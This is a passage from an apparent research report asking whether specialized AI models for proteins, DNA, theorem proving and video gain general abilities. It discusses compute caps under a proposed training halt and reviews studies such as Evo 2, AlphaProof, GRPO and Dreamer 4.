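The last two rows of the table are the most informative. Evo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used similar amounts of compute and both learned by predicting the next token, but DeepSeek-V3 writes essays, proofs and software, while Evo 2 writes DNA.

A model trained by prediction learns whatever reduces its errors. For a language model, that includes some physics, law and plumbing. Genomes record a great deal about cells, and Evo 2 has learned features of genes that nobody labeled for it. But arithmetic and English don't help a model predict genomes, and scaling up its training would not teach it contract law, because genomes contain no facts about law.

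A user also has no way to ask for anything else. Evo 2 accepts a string of DNA and, optionally, a label for the organism, and it returns more DNA, according to NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b*. The nearest equivalent of prompting that researchers have found relies on the order of genes. Bacteria tend to keep genes with related functions close together, so prompting the model with one gene can lead it to generate genes likely to be found nearby. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* used this method with Evo 2's predecessor to generate new genes with a chosen function. GPT-3 similarly picked up tasks from a few examples in its prompt, but here the tasks are limited to those that DNA can express.

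These models also have no goals, but that is less reassuring, because early language models had none either until reinforcement learning turned them into agents that pursue tasks. A developer could train Evo 2 the same way, with a laboratory measurement as the reward. This would presumably make it better at writing DNA to order, since it could still read and write only DNA.

Biologists often call protein and genome models general, which can confuse discussion of a halt on general-purpose training. Evo 2's developers say they emphasized "generalist capabilities", and *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes ESM2, the predecessor of ESM3, as a general-purpose model of proteins. In both cases, the term means that one model handles many biological tasks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* goes further and argues that ESM3 already counts as general-purpose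 under EU law. A biology model can be dangerous without being general, and Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data because of that danger.

If a halt exempted biology models, the computers approved for training them would pose more risk than the models. Evo 2 trained on about 2,000 H100 chips. At full speed, the same cluster could train a language model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about three weeks, using much of the same software. Inspectors who approved another run like Evo 2's would have to check throughout that the training data was DNA.

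Methods developed for specialized models could also improve general ones. StripedHyena began in research on language models, and its developers then improved it on DNA, where a million-letter context is useful. An early scaling study for the first Evo found large differences between network designs on the same data. A method that handles long stretches of DNA with less compute may well do the same for long documents.

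### Do bigger biology models keep improving?

The evidence on scale is mixed and depends on what researchers measure. Larger models reliably get better at predicting hidden or upcoming letters. OpenAI found this with GPT-4b micro, a small version of GPT-4o specialized for proteins. The company reports in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that larger models with more data gave predictable gains, so the team could experiment on small models before training the final one. It also warns that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value, because it is unclear whether the gains carry over to the laboratory.

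On some useful tasks, making the models larger soon stops helping. The ProteinGym benchmark compares models' predictions with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. ESM2 reaches a correlation of about 0.41 with those measurements at 650 million parameters and about 0.40 at 15 billion. A likely explanation is that the model learns how common a sequence is in nature, which depends on the species' ancestry and on which organisms scientists happened to collect, as well as on whether the protein works. A small model learns mainly the broad patterns that keep proteins working, while a large one also begins to learn the effects of ancestry and collection.

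Several recent results suggest that model size was never the main constraint. PoET-2, with 182 million parameters, outperforms protein models orders of magnitude larger, according to its developer's *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning*. Evo 2's developers have released a 20-billion-parameter version that matches the 40-billion one at twice the speed, according to the *Evo 2* project page. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* retrained only the last layer and output stage of existing models, around 3% of their parameters, using one H100 per run.

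On the other side, Alex Rives, who led the ESM work and is now head of science at the research institute Biohub, argues that biology may scale much as language has, now that researchers can draw on billions of proteins sequenced from soil and seawater. Biohub's newest models were trained on 6.8 billion proteins, and its ESMFold2 can beat specialized systems at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, according to Latent.Space. In laboratory tests by the company Profluent of proteins from its ProGen3 models, which have up to 46 billion parameters, the larger models produced working proteins from a wider range of families. They also gained more from further training on laboratory data.

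Weather models seem to have less room to grow. Aurora's developers found that making the model ten times larger cut its prediction error by only about 5%. Real weather data is also limited. The 39 years of records used to train GraphCast contain about 57,000 six-hourly snapshots, and more data has to come mostly from simulations.

If the plateau is real, a cap at 10^24 FLOP would barely affect biologists, since their best models for many tasks were trained with a thousandth of that compute. If Rives is right, they will push for an exemption. Even then, scaling would make the models better at biology, and no evidence so far suggests they would gain abilities outside it.

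### Joining a science model to a language model

Attaching a language model is a much easier way to make a science model general, and many developers did this in 2025 and 2026. Their designs differ mainly in how much of the language model they keep.

*InstructPro2* (2026) takes a scientist's description of a desired function in ordinary English and returns a protein. Its developers built a dataset of 205.7 million pairs of descriptions and proteins. However well the model interprets English, it remains specialized because it can output only proteins.

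*Proteo-R1* (2026) uses two separate models. A language model selects the amino acids that binding to the target depends on, and a diffusion model builds the rest of the protein around them. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* instead goes from protein to text. It passes ESM3's internal representation of a protein to the language model Qwen3, which generates a step-by-step explanation of what the protein probably does. Reinforcement learning against proteins with known functions made these explanations shorter and more accurate. Combining the models took little compute because Qwen3 could draw on what ESM3 had learned from millions of sequences.

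*AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, puts words and amino acids in one shared set of tokens. It generates blocks of tokens by diffusion, as DiffusionGemma does with text. *Calpha* (2026) also aims to make biomolecules native to a general-purpose model.

The same Shanghai laboratory's Intern-S1, from 2025, is the largest-scale example whose training method is known. Its developers started from a general language model in the Qwen3 family, added a vision network, and continued training on about 5 trillion tokens, roughly half of them scientific. About 28 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, so the rule of thumb gives about 8 × 10^23 FLOP for this continued training. That is under the MIRI draft's general cap but eight times its limit for further training of existing models. A 2026 successor, Intern-S1-Pro, has about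 a trillion parameters.

A hybrid stops being specialized when the finished system can still do the unrelated work its language model could do. By this standard, InstructPro2 is specialized, while Intern-S1 is a general-purpose model with extra scientific training. BioReason-Pro is probably general-purpose too, though training on proteins may have weakened some of Qwen3's other skills. Proteo-R1 as a whole only designs proteins, but it contains a language model that someone could extract and use separately.

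The test has to look at the finished system because the amount of scientific data in its training is a poor guide to whether it is general. Intern-S1 trained on trillions of scientific tokens, and a regulator who looked only at that phase might mistake it for a specialized scientific model. All these hybrids get their breadth from text, and adding proteins doesn't remove it. Scientific data might also make the language side better at unrelated reasoning, but the protein hybrids offer little evidence either way, since their developers mostly test them on proteins.

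### GPT-6 designs proteins

The strongest evidence on whether general models gain specialized abilities or specialized models gain general ones came on November 24, 2026, when OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models, which are general-purpose language models, can design proteins through reasoning and code. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes designs, made without a specialized biology model, that showed evidence of binding to five different targets.

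In one case, the task was to design a small protein that would attach to IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed two ways the proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to search for shapes and amino acids that would support each one. Users can also steer a design in plain language.

*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives results from two rounds of laboratory tests with the protein company Onava. In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binding proteins, then specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The second round involved rewriting parts of antibodies and nanobodies (small, simplified antibodies) that already bound. After the redesign, 128 of 182 nanobodies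 (70%) and 179 of 272 antibody fragments (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than in the first round, but keeping an existing bond is easier than creating one.

The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized diffusion model from 2023, reported a 19% success rate for new binders. Reported rates for newer specialized tools such as BindCraft range from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. The studies used different targets and laboratory tests, so the gap between 10.9% and 19% is only a rough guide. Running RFdiffusion's shapes for the same five targets through the same filters would give a cleaner comparison. On MotifBench, a computer-only benchmark, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. For a newer internal OpenAI model, 43.7% of designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

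The 10.9% in the first round reflects the work of the whole pipeline, including the specialized models. GPT-6.2 supplied the shapes, but choosing an amino acid sequence that will fold into a given shape and picking the most promising candidates out of a large pool are hard problems.

Other general models have succeeded by operating specialized tools. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave Claude a single prompt containing the working knowledge of a design campaign, without specifying a binding site, starting shape or sequence. Claude ran the campaign, and its designs worked on 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Teneggi (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, connected a language model to Rosetta, the leading physics-based design program. The agent matched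 specialized models on ordinary amino acids and also handled artificial ones, where learned models fail. Prompting alone often failed to produce valid Rosetta commands, so the team built a structured environment around the program.

General models have therefore learned to design proteins, but protein models have not gained comparable general abilities. GPT-6's training text presumably included much of the published work in structural biology, along with a great deal of geometry and code, and this was enough for it to design a respectable binder. ESM3 trained on far more proteins but on no text that teaches geometry, and it remains a protein model.

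This also affects how much a cap on specialized models would limit biologists. In tests before its June 2026 release, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was already good at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design workflows, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). If a halt left such models in service, biologists who could not train another Evo 2 could still have an existing general model build and run smaller tools.

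## Does learning to prove theorems teach reasoning that works elsewhere?

Solving a hard mathematics problem takes skills that programmers and lawyers also use, such as splitting a question into cases, checking each step and dropping an approach that isn't working. Predicting amino acids doesn't require any of these skills. If training in a single field can teach general reasoning, that field is most likely to be mathematics.

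So far, training methods developed for mathematics have carried over to other areas better than the skills models learn from it. An algorithm invented to train a small mathematics model was later used to build one of the first openly available reasoning models. Experiments on whether training on mathematics helps models with other subjects have given mixed results. Meanwhile, general-purpose models have caught up with specialized systems at proving theorems.

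### A program that checks proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem, and Lean shows the proof state, which lists what the user may assume and what remains to prove. The user then types a tactic, a short command that changes the state.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of proving that every natural number is even or odd. The tactic "intro n" picks an arbitrary number n, which leaves the goal of showing that this n is even or odd. The tactic "induction n" can then split that goal into two parts, showing that 0 is even or odd and showing that if a number k is even or odd, then so is k + 1. A few more tactics prove each part. When no goals remain, Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the language, checks the whole proof against the rules of logic.

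A proof assistant's kernel is a very good source of reward for reinforcement learning because it accepts or rejects a proof, usually within seconds and with very little computation. The reward model behind ChatGPT, by contrast, can give high scores to an answer that only sounds right. Developers don't need to know the solutions, so a model can practice on statements that nobody has proved.

The kernel checks the proof, but it can't check that the theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation of a hard problem can turn out to be trivially true. Training software also has to reject proofs that contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The reward is also all or nothing, so a proof with one small gap scores the same as nonsense, and a weak model may go a long time without any signal to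 learn from.

### How AlphaProof trained

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning from search. The company announced it in July 2024 and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

Its network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on human-written Lean proofs, where it learned to predict the next tactic from the current state. The network outputs a list of tactics worth trying and an estimate of how many steps remain.

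People have written far too few Lean proofs for large-scale reinforcement learning, so AlphaProof's team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced several versions of many problems, for a total of about 80 million formal statements, a figure that Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also gives. Translation errors did little harm because AlphaProof could still practice by proving or disproving the mistranslated statements.

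AlphaProof tries to prove a statement by building a tree of possible proofs. The network suggests tactics, Lean runs them, and each one that works produces a new state from which the search can continue. The search mostly follows promising branches but sometimes tries less explored ones. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favors short proofs. When a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts, so a proof that opens with two tactics and then splits into parts of one and three steps scores −5. The search therefore starts with the part that looks hardest.

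Every verified proof then becomes training data. The network learns to suggest the tactics that worked and to estimate the remaining steps more accurately, which makes the next search more effective. A scheduling program favors problems that AlphaProof has not solved or can solve only some of the time, and assigns more search to those it repeatedly fails to solve.

This was not enough for the hardest contest problems, so the team added a last stage that trained AlphaProof on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. A language model generated many of these variants, including special cases, generalizations and versions with one condition removed. AlphaProof trained on them, sometimes for days, until it could prove the original. Mathematicians who are stuck often do something similar with easier cases.

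At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, because Lean's main library didn't cover Olympiad geometry well enough. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

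Its training also took a lot of compute, which Chen and Jiang put at tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). If the chips were TPU v4s running at full speed, 10,000 TPU-days would be about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and 42,000 would reach the 10^24 cap in the MIRI draft. The true total is probably well below these full-speed figures, since the chips must often wait for Lean, but a rerun would almost certainly need the inspectors' approval.

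Later provers have needed much less. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that a team led from Princeton released in 2025, doesn't use tree search, as AlphaProof did. It writes a complete proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. When it fails on a hard problem, its developers generate easier related statements for it to practice on. The version with 32 billion parameters proved about 90% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of formalized contest problems, and a version with only 8 billion outperformed a DeepSeek prover about 80 times its size. But the team fine-tuned Goedel-Prover-V2 from Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, so it started with abilities that AlphaProof's developers had to build themselves.

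### From a mathematics model to DeepSeek-R1

The clearest transfer from mathematics to general models did not involve Lean. In February 2024, DeepSeek released a 7-billion-parameter model made by further training a coding model on 120 billion tokens of mathematical text from the web, along with some code and ordinary writing. It scored 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, close to the scores of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra at the time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) credits this score partly to the data and partly to a new reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

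GRPO is a simplified version of PPO. To judge whether an attempt went better than expected, PPO trains a second network, which takes up a great deal of memory when the main model is a large language model. GRPO drops it. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares each answer with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

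Here R_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage. Training then maximizes the average, over all the tokens in all the answers, of

min( r × A_i, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × KL

The first part comes from PPO, with the ratio r now calculated for each token. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. Training therefore makes the tokens of the two correct answers considerably more likely and the tokens of the six wrong answers slightly less likely. If six of the eight are right, each correct answer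 has an advantage of only about 0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. As with AlphaProof's scheduler, most of the learning comes from problems that the model can solve some of the time.

Eleven months later, DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1. It first made R1-Zero by applying GRPO, with simple rules as the reward, to the base model DeepSeek-V3, which had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rules required the final answer to match the known one, code to run correctly, and the response to follow a set format. R1-Zero reasoned well without being shown how, but its writing was hard to read and mixed several languages.

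*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the additional training stages that fixed this. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and ran GRPO again. It then collected the model's best answers, added ordinary tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned on the combined set of about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning used human preferences as well as rules.

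GRPO reached a general model faster than any of the earlier methods, even the Transformer, which took a year. It also came from the kind of project that a halt would probably allow. By the rule of thumb, one pass over 120 billion tokens with 7 billion parameters takes about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, half the MIRI draft's approval threshold. The actual run was larger because it included other text, but even several times that total would be far below the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of existing models.

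The rewards used to train R1 are looser than Lean's. A model gets full credit for the right number even if its reasoning is bad, while Lean would reject the proof. DeepSeek evidently found that comparing final answers was good enough, and this method works for any question with a known answer, including many in science and programming.

### Does practice at mathematics help elsewhere?

Even if GRPO works on general models, mathematics might be only a convenient subject to use it on. Several teams have tested whether mathematics itself helps by training models on mathematics alone and measuring how their performance on other tasks changes.

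Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five kinds of training. Training on short worked solutions transferred worst to other reasoning. After training on such solutions mixed with ordinary conversation, two models with 7 billion parameters improved greatly at grade-school word problems (one went from 41% to 72%) but got worse on six of eight tests of other reasoning. Continued pretraining on mathematical text transferred better, improving DeepSeek's model on six of the eight tests, though a second model improved on only four.

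Long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO is a version of the general model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on just 817 mathematics problems whose long solutions include second thoughts and corrections. It scored higher than the original on all six tests outside mathematics. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, its score rose from 26% to 45%, and its average answer grew from about 700 tokens to 2,700.

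Zhou and colleagues then took the problems used to train a similar model, s1.1, had GPT-4o rewrite the long solutions as short ones, and trained on those. The new model did worse than the original Qwen on five of the six tests. Since the problems were the same, the difference must come from the style of the solutions. Training on 817 problems probably didn't teach a model much logic that it hadn't seen in pretraining. More likely, it taught the model to use an ability it already had by thinking for longer before answering.

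Skills learned through reinforcement learning also transfer, but studies disagree about how much. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems. One version imitated a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, guided only by the final answers. Both improved at mathematics. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the imitating version fell from 69% to 42%, while the GRPO version scored 70%. The GRPO version also gained 11 points at programming.

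In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the same Qwen model and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 48,000 problems from the same collection. The table gives the models' scores (in percent) before and after training on mathematics alone.

| Test | What it measures | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
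| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
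| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Some of these gains are suspicious. Before any training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in one study and 54.3% in the other. Only a difference in prompts or scoring could explain that, so most of the 55-point gain that Huan and colleagues measured probably has little to do with planning. Base models often give rambling answers or answers that the grading software can't read, and almost any reinforcement learning fixes this. Gemma had already been trained as an assistant, so it had less room for this kind of improvement, and its scores hardly rose except on CoQA.

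Qwen also lost some skills in the later study. Its score on a test of using software tools fell from 31% to 23%, and it became worse at refusing harmful requests. In one tool-use example, the trained model made the correct call but then invented more of the exchange and called the tool again, which the grader marked as wrong. Gemma's score on the tool-use test rose from 43% to 53%.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely helped with programming or science, and that the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning damaged other skills less than imitation did, but that the gains outside mathematics were small.

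Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested transfer between fields in both directions. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from a single field: mathematics, science, general puzzles or "knights and knaves" riddles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. Training on mathematics raised the riddle score by 9 points, while training on the riddles raised it by 77. But training on the riddles raised the mathematics score by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics.

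Riddles about liars contain no algebra, so the model must have learned the algebra in pretraining, and any reinforcement learning that rewarded careful work was enough to bring it out. Yang and colleagues suggest the same explanation. They add that logic riddles are probably rare in pretraining data, so training in other fields had less riddle-solving ability to bring out. They also found that the gains can be lost with further training. When they trained a copy on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%.

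### New skills or better use of old ones

Cheng and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the strategies the models used. They had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after training, and used another model to sort the answers by method. Qwen used an average of 3.2 methods per question before training and 2.7 after. On one programming problem, the untrained model compared every pair of numbers in some attempts and used a faster binary search in others, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times.

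One theory is that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model chooses each strategy it already has. Performance on another task then improves if the strategies that work in mathematics also suit that task, and drops if the task needs a strategy that mathematics training has made rare. This would explain why training on the same problems can improve one model's performance elsewhere and lower another's, since the two start out preferring different strategies.

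Results on AIME 2024, an American math contest, also fit the theory. Training raised the chance of a correct answer on the first try from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 tries per problem, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems at least once, while the trained model solved only 83%. This comparison calls for some caution, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a model with 1,024 tries will sometimes guess the right answer by chance.

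Other results don't fit so well. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that never appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. On BoxNet, a planning task that the untrained model almost always failed, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. It is hard to tell from 16 attempts whether training created these methods or only made very rare ones common. The difference may not matter much to a user, because a method that appears once in a thousand attempts is close to useless.

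These experiments all rewarded correct final answers in ordinary language, and none used Lean. Direct tests of whether formal proving helps with other reasoning are scarce. The closest is *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), in which a model practiced finding counterexamples to false claims and a program checked each one. The model's scores rose on four standard mathematics tests, and the gain came from reinforcement learning, not from an earlier stage of copying worked examples. But the tests, like the training, were all mathematical. Short solutions transferred poorly in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, which is some reason to doubt that terse lists of Lean tactics would transfer better.

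### General models catch up

Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement of AlphaProof also mentioned an experimental system, built on Gemini, that worked on Olympiad problems in ordinary language without translating them into Lean. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI succeeded with that approach. Working in plain English and within the contestants' time limit, each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and reached the gold-medal score. In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on that year's problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

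General models then became very good at Lean as well. The Putnam is an annual 12-problem mathematics contest for American and Canadian university students. Seed-Prover 1.5, a system trained specifically for Lean, solved 11 of the 2025 problems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, solved all 12, as did the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent. Numina's developers built their agent without training a prover, by connecting Claude Code, a general programming assistant, to Lean and to tools for looking up theorems. Proving in Lean is a kind of programming, and companies had already spent heavily on making general models good at programming.

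Much larger projects followed in the fall of 2026. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under the direction of one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents completed it in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Axiom develops its own Lean system, so Anthropic's project is better evidence that general agents are enough.

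The same pattern appears in protein design, where GPT-6 learned to design proteins but no protein model learned to do anything else. AlphaProof can't even do all of mathematics, because it works only with concepts already defined in Lean and outputs only Lean tactics. Its network trained on code and mathematical text, which gives it a broader base than ESM3 or Evo 2, but its developers never trained it to use that breadth.

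### What a Lean prover still adds

A prover built only for Lean is still useful when cost matters. The smaller version of Goedel-Prover-V2 runs on a single graphics card, so a researcher can cheaply try thousands of proofs of a routine step. A general agent could also call such a model for the routine parts of a long proof, and some strong systems already combine the two styles. Harmonic's Aristotle pairs a model trained for proof search with a second process that reasons in ordinary language, and reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

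Lean itself matters more than any prover built for it, because it reduces how much people have to check. Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, reasons in ordinary language and checks its own drafts. Chen and Jiang report that it went through 700 open problems from a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved four by itself and found that nine others already had published solutions, but human experts had to read the candidate answers to establish which were correct and new. To check a Lean proof, they need only confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended one. This makes a project like Axiom's possible, because nobody could reread thousands of pages from dozens of agents.

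The same property makes Lean valuable for training general models. A company that already has a strong general model can have it practice on millions of formal problems without human graders or purchased solutions. Under the MIRI draft, the company could do this until it reached the limit on further training for each existing model. It could accurately describe the work as research in pure mathematics.

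## Are video and world models acquiring general abilities?

Video covers nearly as much of the world as text does. People film surgery, traffic, cooking and thunderstorms, and a model that predicts all of this well has to learn something about each. Protein models stayed narrow because their data contains only proteins, but that reason doesn't apply to video.

Large video models have picked up many visual skills that nobody trained them for. But language models contribute a lot to the systems with the widest abilities, and the systems that learned without language are much narrower.

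### From predicting frames to practicing inside them

Most video generators are diffusion models. Like image generators, they learn to remove noise, usually guided by a text description. When a clip is mostly noise, guessing the original well depends on knowing what such scenes usually contain and how things in them move.

A world model also takes actions as input, such as a key press or the movement of a robot arm. It estimates

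P(next state | past states, action)

so it can show what would follow from turning left and, from the same starting point, what would follow from turning right. An agent can then practice inside the model. It picks an action, the world model generates the result, another network scores that result, and reinforcement learning does the rest. The agent can't damage anything, and practice costs only computation. The main difficulty is that each frame builds on earlier generated frames, so small errors pile up.

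### Genie and worlds made frame by frame

Google DeepMind's Genie turns a description or an image into a scene that a user can move through. It calculates each frame from the description, the previous frames and the user's latest action, without storing a map or a 3D model. If the user walks away from a building and comes back a minute later, the model has to recover its appearance from the earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that version 3 generated 24 frames a second and that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. This consistency emerged from training without being explicitly programmed.

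Genie 4 followed on October 27, 2026, with sound and what Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) call "advanced physics" in *Genie 4*. Users can change the scene by typing while they explore it. A session lasts about a minute, and Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says objects can drift or change, especially in longer sessions. In the launch videos, viewers noticed a castle tower change from square to round and a motorcyclist gain a helmet mid-ride, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*. These promotional clips don't give an error rate, but an ordinary game engine doesn't make this kind of mistake because it stores where everything is. Popular AI also points out that Google published no physics benchmark that others could rerun, so it is hard to tell whether Genie 4 has learned how momentum works or only what collisions look like.

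Genie 4 also relies on two other models. Gemini Omni, a Google model that generates many kinds of media, helps keep appearance and behavior realistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash processes the frames as they arrive, plans the next events and checks that they happened. Some of the sensible cause and effect in Genie 4's scenes therefore comes from a general-purpose model.

### V-JEPA 2 and the prediction of features

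A model that predicts pixels spends much of its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, predicts a more abstract description instead. The training software cuts a clip into small patches and hides many of them. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, or features, and a second network uses these to guess the features of the hidden patches:

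loss = | predicted features − features computed from the full clip |

If the same network produced both sides of this subtraction, it could make the difference zero without learning anything about the video, by giving every patch identical features. The features of the full clip therefore come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training doesn't adjust directly.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a billion-parameter encoder on over a million hours of internet video, without any text, then froze it and trained small classifiers on its features. One classifier recognized actions in short clips with 77.3% accuracy. Another predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next, and its top five guesses included the right action about 40% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best model. Scale helped only modestly. Increasing the number of clips from 2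 million to 22 million added 1 point to average accuracy across six tests, and tripling the size of the encoder added 1.5.

To turn this into a world model, the team trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, along with the robot's movements. The user supplies a picture of the desired result. Planning software uses the predictor to simulate sequences of movements, chooses the one whose predicted features end up closest to the picture's, has the robot make the first movement, and plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and moved objects this way, though neither laboratory had supplied any training data.

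### Dreamer 4 and Minecraft

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a Dreamer agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by playing it for 100 million steps. A real robot or car can't be allowed that many mistakes. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore gave their new agent, Dreamer 4, the harder task of learning only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practicing in the game.

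Training had three stages. First, one network learned to compress each frame into tokens, and a second, with 1.6 billion parameters, learned to predict the next frame's tokens from the earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The second network runs at 21 frames a second on a single H100 because it needs only four denoising steps per frame, while a typical diffusion model needs 64 or more. Second, the developers gave this network extra outputs that predict what a human player would do next and whether a task has succeeded. Third, the agent practiced in games that the network generated, starting from recorded moments. The learning algorithm uses only whether each generated outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, and a penalty keeps the agent close to human play.

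The agent then played 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond typically takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and experienced players need about 20 minutes. No earlier agent had found one without practicing in the game. The developers supplied the agent's long-range plan as a fixed sequence of subtasks.

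For comparison, Hafner and colleagues built an agent from Gemma 3, Google's open general-purpose model. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. When this agent and the one based on the world model both learned only by imitating players, the one based on the world model still did better, although Gemma's pretraining had used far more data and compute. Learning to predict a game evidently teaches a network things that are useful for playing it, but it doesn't make the network useful for anything else.

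A second result matters more for general ability because it concerns how much video a world model could learn from. Most video on the web has no record of what the person filming or playing did. The team trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. On both measures of picture accuracy, the model got at least 85% of the benefit of having every action. When the recorded actions came only from Minecraft's ordinary world, the model learned how those actions work in the game's two other dimensions, which it had seen only in video without recorded actions. A developer could train mostly on web video and add a small number of recordings with actions, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2.

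### What Veo 3 can do without being trained for it

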